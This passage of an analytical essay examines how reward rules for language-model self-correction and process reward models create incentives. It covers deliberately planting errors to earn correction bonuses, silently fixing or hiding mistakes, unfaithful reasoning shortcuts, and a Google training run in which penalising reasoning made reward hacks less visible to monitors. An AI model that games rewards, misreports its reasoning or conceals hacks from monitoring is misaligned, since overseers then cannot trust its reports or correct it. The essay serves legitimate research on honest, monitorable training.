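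Training the model to imitate successful corrections helped it mainly by teaching it not to change its answers. Ordinary reinforcement learning had a similar result. On the training problems, a model can earn as much reward by giving its best answer first and keeping it as by correcting a worse one.

Kumar and colleagues therefore trained in two stages. In the first, they rewarded right second attempts while keeping the first attempts close to those of the original model, so that there were still mistakes to correct. In the second stage, they rewarded both attempts and added a bonus to the second:

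bonus = α(r₂ − r₁)

r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and α was 10. Turning a wrong answer into a right one earned a bonus of 10, and doing the reverse cost 10.

Rewarding corrections seems to encourage a model to make errors deliberately so that it can fix them. If the first attempt also received credit for the second attempt's reward, multiplied by a discount γ, a model that was right both times would earn 1 + γ. A model that was deliberately wrong and then right would earn γ(1 + α), where α is the bonus for the correction. The deliberate error would therefore earn more whenever γα is greater than 1. With no discount (γ = 1) and α = 10, it would earn 11 instead of 2.

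But the researchers set γ to zero, so each attempt received only its own reward and a wrong first attempt gained nothing from the later bonus. They also tried γ = 0.8 with α = 1, and the model again learned not to change its answers. Since γα was only 0.8, deliberately planting an error wouldn't have increased the total reward, so the result doesn't show whether a larger bonus would have encouraged planting.

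After both stages, accuracy was 60.0% on the first attempt and 64.4% on the second. Without the bonus, the gain between attempts fell from 4.4 points to 2.6. Most of the improvement over the original model came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, which happened on 1.4% of problems, down from 15.8%. The share of problems where the model corrected a wrong answer rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%, though it also had fewer wrong first answers to correct.

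Later methods often put the mistake in the model's input, so training never rewards the model for making it. *ScRPO* (2025) puts one of the model's own failed solutions in the prompt and has the model reflect and try again. The reward depends on whether the new answer is right, but training applies it only to the reflection.

*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) takes the choice between carrying on and repairing as its training example. The model is given a correct opening followed by a wrong step, together with two possible continuations. One flags the error and corrects it, and the other builds on it. Training minimises

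−log σ(β[log(π(c)/π₀(c)) − log(π(d)/π₀(d))])

where c is the correction, d is the continuation that builds on the error, π is the probability the model gives to each, π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy of the model, β is a constant, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Minimising this makes the correction more probable relative to the other continuation. In the fraction problem, the model would learn to prefer "that should be 2/5" to 5x = 9x − 21, although the second line is valid. This is almost the reverse of follow-through credit.

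The researchers built 8,416 such examples and compared the method with Step-DPO, which trains a model to prefer a right next step to a wrong one but includes no examples of repairs. Across seven models, average accuracy on four tests was 0.1 to 2.3 points higher than with Step-DPO. The method also includes a second round of training, which may account for some of the small gain.

A model could also earn a reward for repair by "correcting" a step that was right. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) guards against this by ranking its criteria for good reflection. The first is truthfulness: the model mustn't invent errors in correct steps or approve wrong ones. A reflection must be truthful before it can earn reward for the other criteria, such as proposing a valid correction. This should catch an invented error but not a planted one, because if the solver really has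 written 3/5, a reflection that calls it wrong is truthful.

### Do models that fix planted errors fix their own?

Developers can also plant errors to give models practice in correcting them. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tried this on four-digit multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles, using three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. A fifth of the worked solutions contained one to four planted errors. The words "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step followed each error. Training taught the models to write the admission and the correction, but skipped the wrong step so that they wouldn't learn to produce it.

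The practice barely improved accuracy on multiplication. On Sudoku, two models improved by roughly 10% and the third didn't improve. To find out why, the researchers gave each model unfinished solutions that ended in an error. They planted some of the errors, and the others came from a version of the same model trained only on correct solutions.

On Sudoku, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 recognised 94% of the planted errors but only 8% of the natural ones. On multiplication, Google's Gemma 3 recognised 83% of the planted errors but only 20% of the natural ones. Qwen2.5 recognised 78% of the natural errors on multiplication but corrected only 40% of them, and in a quarter of the cases where it failed, it repeated the original mistake.

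The planted errors were realistic. In multiplication, the program that generated them could exactly reproduce at least 95% of a sample of each model's natural errors. Wu and colleagues conclude that an error's context matters. A natural error appears where the model is prone to make it, so the error is likely to seem plausible when the model rechecks its work. A random error in the same place is easier to spot.

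If this holds for larger models, a model that plants errors to earn a bonus may get very good at fixing those errors without getting better at finding its real ones. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) tests models both on solutions that researchers deliberately corrupted and on the models' own mistakes, and a good score on the first kind may likewise be weak evidence of skill on the second. The results also favour training on the model's own mistakes, as *ScRPO* does. *S²R* (2025) first trains models to imitate records of up to three wrong solutions, each followed by a check that identifies the mistake, and then a right one. It then uses reinforcement learning to train them on solutions they write themselves.

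## Honesty about errors under each marking rule

A solution can reach the right answer and still mislead its reader. In the silent correction of the fraction problem, the solver derives x = 5.25 from the miscopied 3/5 and then writes 14. The working shown doesn't support 14, so it must have come from somewhere else, perhaps from working the solver left out or from a memory of the problem. The uncorrected solution has the wrong answer, but it is more honest about where its answer came from, because the reader can trace 5.25 back to the 3/5. The acknowledged correction is just as honest and also has the right answer.

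Honesty here means only that the text accurately describes how the solver reached the answer. A solver who miscopies a number without noticing is honest but mistaken. A silent correction misleads the reader even if the solver didn't mean to deceive. For example, a language model still has the question in its input, so it might compute 14 from the question without detecting that step 2 was wrong.

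The marking rules treat the three endings differently. The table adds up step labels worth +1 or −1, as before, and counts the correction as a fifth step. The last row shows an outcome reward.

| Rule | Uncorrected | Acknowledged correction | Silent correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-through (local validity) | 2 | 3 | 1 or 3 |
| Every step after the error wrong | −2 | −3 | −3 |
| Wrong until repaired | −2 | −1 | −3 or −1 |
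| Final answer only | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Two of the rules give the silent correction two possible totals because the marker has to decide whether the bare "x = 14" continues from x = 5.25 or from the question. It doesn't follow from x = 5.25, so a marker who takes the first reading would count it as a new native error, while one who assumes that the solver went back and reworked the problem would accept it because it follows from the question. Under follow-through labels, the acknowledged correction therefore earns more than the silent one only if the marker won't assume that unexplained lines are justified. Admitting the mistake makes no difference to the reward if every step after an error counts as wrong, or if only the answer counts.

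### Working towards a known answer

The benefit of the doubt is hardest to justify when the solver knows the answer in advance. Suppose the question had been "Show that the numerator is 14." A solver whose algebra leads to 5.25 can still write "so x = 14" on the last line, or change an earlier number so that the working gives 14.

SQA does not award the last mark of a "show that" question on follow-through from an earlier error, unless the marking instructions make an exception. SQA gives no reason, but an obvious one is that valid work from a wrong value will usually lead to a wrong result. A candidate who makes an error and still arrives at the required result has therefore probably made a second error or forced the ending. The final line is poor evidence of skill because the question paper supplied it. SQA also warns markers more generally that a correct answer doesn't necessarily earn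 all the available marks.

The rule removes the gain from forcing the answer, but it doesn't reward candidates for admitting an error. A candidate who writes "I get 5.25, so I must have made a mistake somewhere" also loses the last mark, and would get the same total as one who forced the answer without telling the marker that anything was wrong.

Language models sometimes force an answer that the question doesn't supply. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for this in solutions to problems from the Putnam, a hard mathematics competition for American and Canadian undergraduates. They used 215 problems whose answers are difficult to guess and kept only the solutions with correct answers. A language model identified the steps each argument depended on and flagged solutions where any of those steps was clearly illogical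 and not acknowledged as such. The researchers then reviewed the flagged solutions by hand.

One problem asks for which positive integers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a solution for n = 1 and tried one set of numbers for n = 2, which failed. It then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" had ruled out every n greater than 1. The answer, n = 1, is right, but the response contains no such examination.

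When Arcuschin and colleagues showed the strongest models their own steps in a separate conversation, the models classified them as clearly illogical, which suggests they were able to recognise the gaps. Memorised answers don't fully explain the results, because the shortcuts also appeared on the 2024 competition, which took place after the models' training data ended. Manual review confirmed 14 of the 17 cases flagged in that competition. Models trained to reason at length took fewer shortcuts than ordinary models from the same companies.

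These shortcuts differ from silent corrections because the models were covering a gap in the argument, not repairing a wrong value. Both earn the full outcome reward if the final answer is right, whatever the quality of the reasoning before it. Arcuschin and colleagues expect such shortcuts to continue because training on final answers rewards neither correct steps nor an accurate account of them.

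### Does strict marking encourage concealment?

Scoring the steps should discourage bad arguments for right answers, which Uesato and colleagues also found in models trained on answers alone. But it might encourage models to hide their mistakes. The argument has three premises:

1. Errors that the marker can see cost reward.
2. A model can avoid the cost by making fewer errors or by making them harder to see.
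3. Hiding an error is sometimes easier than avoiding it.

The first premise is true of any rule that marks steps, including follow-through, but the size of the penalty can differ. When the reward is the sum of the labels, marking all later steps wrong makes the penalty for the slip in step 2 of the four-step fraction solution three times as large as it is with follow-through credit. When the reward is the lowest step score, the penalty is the same under both rules, so follow-through credit would not reduce the incentive to hide the error.

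The second premise depends on how the marker treats missing working, and some human markers are very lenient about it. Henderson, Yerushalmi and colleagues (2004), in *Grading student problem solutions*, asked 30 physics instructors in Minnesota to mark solutions to an exam problem out of 10. Two of the solutions, by students D and E, had the right numerical answer. Student D explained the reasoning in detail and made two mistakes that cancelled out. Student E wrote a few equations with no explanation. Each of E's equations also appeared in D's solution, with trivial changes at most, so E could have used the same reasoning and made the same mistakes.

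Thirteen instructors marked E higher, 12 marked D higher, and five gave both the same mark. Yet almost all reported telling their students to show their reasoning. Interviews with six of them suggested that they marked against their own advice because, although they wanted to see reasoning, they were reluctant to take marks off a solution that might be correct. One gave E full marks and D 7.5, and remarked that E's solution "doesn't say anything wrong".

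Henderson and colleagues describe this as a question of who carries the burden of proof. Five of the six instructors put it on themselves and needed evidence of a mistake before deducting points. The sixth needed evidence of understanding before giving points, and marked D above E, 5.5 to 4.

A student who compared marks with a classmate could reasonably conclude that explaining is risky. The study did not test whether students do conclude this, because it recorded the instructors' marks and not what students did afterwards. The researchers had also drawn boxes around D's mistakes to save time, so no instructor could overlook them, as some would have in ordinary marking.

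Follow-through credit would have limited D's losses to the two mistakes, but E would still have lost nothing. Examination boards can also close the gap by withholding marks from answers without working. At SQA, a correct answer without working normally earns nothing, so a candidate who suspects an error in their working has less to gain from leaving it out than at AQA.

Some process reward models (PRMs) have scored work as leniently as the instructors scored Student E's. They gave high scores to the padding in Gao and colleagues' experiment and to the plans without solutions in Cheng and colleagues'. Neither group was studying honesty, and the models that wrote this text may have learned to do so more because it earned high scores than because it avoided low ones. But both groups found that text with nothing to mark wrong can score higher than a real attempt.

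### When hiding the working pays

The third premise, that hiding is sometimes easier, depends on how much a model needs its written steps. Suppose a model gets 70% of its answers right when it writes out every step and 50% when it writes a vague outline. A right answer earns 1. The PRM catches every error in full working but only a fifth of the errors behind an outline, and each error it catches costs P. The average rewards are:

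- Full working: 0.7 − 0.3P
- Outline: 0.5 − 0.1P

Hiding the working raises the score only if P is above 1. Suppose the model gets better at reasoning without writing, so that it gets 65% right from an outline. The outline earns 0.65 − 0.07P, and hiding the working raises the score once P is above about 0.22. If a slip loses 0.6 when all later steps count as wrong (P = 0.6) and 0.2 with follow-through credit (P = 0.2), which is the three-to-one ratio from the four-step example, this model would score higher by hiding its working under the first-error rule, but slightly higher by showing it with follow-through credit.

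All these numbers are made up, but models seem to be moving in that direction. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) found that models reason better without written steps when their base model predicts text more accurately, and that some changes of architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what it writes in its reasoning. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

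In September 2026, people argued publicly about one such model, OpenAI's Astra. According to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head". Other reports suggested that OpenAI had deliberately limited what outsiders could see of the model's output, which would make it harder to tell how much of its reasoning was unwritten.

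### A penalty on written reasoning

Google has more direct evidence of what happens when training penalises a model for what it writes. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes an analysis of a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking applied by accident to the model's reasoning as well as its answers. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

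| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words associated with hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the scoring procedure, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the fall. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

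The 61% figure is based on word counts, so it doesn't mean the model concealed 61% of its hacks. At the end of training, its reasoning still mentioned nearly two-thirds of them. The result is worrying mainly because the two trends went in opposite directions, so anyone monitoring the run by searching for suspicious words would have thought the problem was shrinking.

Hacks also differ from mistakes in what training rewards. A model that writes code to pass the tests without solving the problem earns reward if nobody notices, so training can reinforce both taking the shortcut and not mentioning it. Miscopying 2/5 normally loses the reward for a right answer, so training doesn't reinforce the slip, and a model that hasn't noticed the slip can't be choosing to hide it.

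Google's result is more relevant to what happens after the solver notices its error. If it realises that step 2 is wrong, it can say so or go straight to the right answer, 14. Both earn the reward for a right answer, but if the PRM gives low scores to lines like "step 2 should have had 2/5", training will favour leaving them out. Some PRMs may already score such lines low. The PRMs that Yang and colleagues tested accepted fewer self-corrected solutions than error-free ones, though it isn't clear how much of the gap came from the admissions rather than the errors.

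### Open and unexplained recoveries

*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (Yee, Li and colleagues, 2024) bears on whether models mention their corrections when no penalty is involved. It tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B on school-level word problems. For each model, the researchers took solutions with valid reasoning and a right answer, changed a number in the working, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. They checked by hand that carrying the wrong number forward would have given a wrong answer, so a right answer meant that the model had recovered from the error.

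Three annotators then sorted the recoveries by what the model had written. The researchers called a recovery "faithful" if the text showed where the right value came back, and "unfaithful" if the right answer appeared with no explanation or after incoherent text. A recovery could count as faithful without mentioning the error if the model redid the calculation or restated the right value, so "open" and "unexplained" are better names for the two groups.

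In one experiment, the researchers planted either a small error (adding 1 to the right value) or a large one (adding 101). The figures below are shares of all responses on ASDiv, one of the four problem sets.

| Model | Open, small error | Open, large error | Unexplained, small error | Unexplained, large error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 47% | 86% | 29% | 11% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3% | 2% | 61% | 85% |
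| Llama 3 70B | 7% | 22% | 49% | 70% |

All three models recovered more often from large errors than from small ones, but only GPT-4 showed the correction in most of its recoveries. Claude 3 Opus almost never showed it, so a reader of its solutions would have seen a wrong number followed by a right answer.

In another experiment, the prompt asked the models to be careful to notice and fix mistakes. Claude 3 Opus's open recoveries rose from about 3% of responses to about 15%, and the other two models also recovered openly more often. The instruction had a smaller effect on the overall recovery rate, and no detectable effect on it for Llama 3. By contrast, when the earlier text contained random typing errors, Claude 3 Opus recovered nearly every time, and nearly always without explanation.

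Another test of GPT-4 resembles the fraction problem. On ASDiv, GPT-4 openly recovered from the planted error in 67% of responses when the error was a miscopied number, but in only 16% when it was a miscalculation that had already appeared twice in the working. Unexplained recoveries stayed at about a third. So a model that has carried on from a wrong value may be less likely to correct it openly, which is a reason to be cautious about rewarding it for carrying on. But the gap may have another cause, because GPT-4 could check a miscopied number against the question but had to recalculate the other one.

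Yee and colleagues conclude that open and unexplained recoveries come from distinct mechanisms, because the same change can increase one and reduce the other. They slightly overstate how consistent this pattern is, since large errors increased both kinds in Llama 3. The errors were also planted, and Wu and colleagues later found that small models recognise planted errors far more readily than their own. All three models are now old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. The more lasting result is that a model can get better at recovering from errors without getting better at showing the correction in its reasoning.

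### Rewarding an accurate admission

If admitting an error and avoiding one are separate skills, developers can reward them separately. DeepSeek did this in 2025 with DeepSeekMath-V2, a model that writes mathematical proofs. An earlier version tended to call its own proofs correct even when a separate verifier model easily found flaws in them. DeepSeek therefore had the model follow each proof with an assessment of it, including a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, and used this reward:

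R = 0.76s + 0.24m(1 − |s′ − s|)

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the model's own score, and m, between 0 and 1, measures whether the written assessment is sound. With a sound assessment, a flawed proof earns 0.24 if the model scores it 0, and nothing if the model claims it is perfect. A correct proof that the model recognises as correct earns 1, so the model can't gain by writing a bad proof and admitting that it is flawed.

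The reward can favour a claim of certainty even when the model is unsure. Suppose the model estimates a 60% chance that its proof is perfect and a 40% chance that it is worthless. Taking m as 1, the second part of the reward averages 0.144 if the model claims a score of 1, 0.12 if it claims 0.5 and 0.096 if it claims 0. The reward also depends on the verifier, so if the verifier misses a real error and gives the proof full marks, a model that correctly reports the error loses up to 0.24.

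DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam. The system also checked and revised its proofs many times, so these results don't show how much the reward for self-assessment contributed or whether it made the model more honest elsewhere.

In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), OpenAI researchers had a model answer and then asked it for a confession, a report on whether it had followed its instructions and where it had fallen short. A judge scored the confession only for honesty, and that score did not affect the reward for the answer. A model that had cheated could therefore confess without losing the reward it had gained by cheating.

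Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. Because those cases include ones where the model didn't misbehave, the share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed must be higher. Confessions don't prevent the behaviour they report, and they work only for things the model can recognise. A solver who still believes the question has 3/5 in it won't confess the error, however strongly training rewards honesty.

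### What follow-through credit can do for honesty

Follow-through credit reduces the marks lost for a visible error, which removes one reason to hide it. But it doesn't reward a model more for admitting the error than for carrying on, and it doesn't stop the model from leaving out its working, unless the PRM gives no credit for lines that the text doesn't support. Withholding credit for those lines would probably do more to encourage honest solutions than follow-through credit itself.

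Follow-through labels may be more useful for judging a model's admissions of error. Suppose a developer rewards a model for labelling its own steps accurately, and the model correctly reports that it miscopied a fraction in step 2 of a four-step solution but that steps 3 and 4 follow from what it wrote. If the answer key marks every step after the error wrong, two of the model's four labels count as wrong, and it would earn more by reporting three mistakes when it made one. If the key records validity and soundness separately, the accurate report earns full marks.
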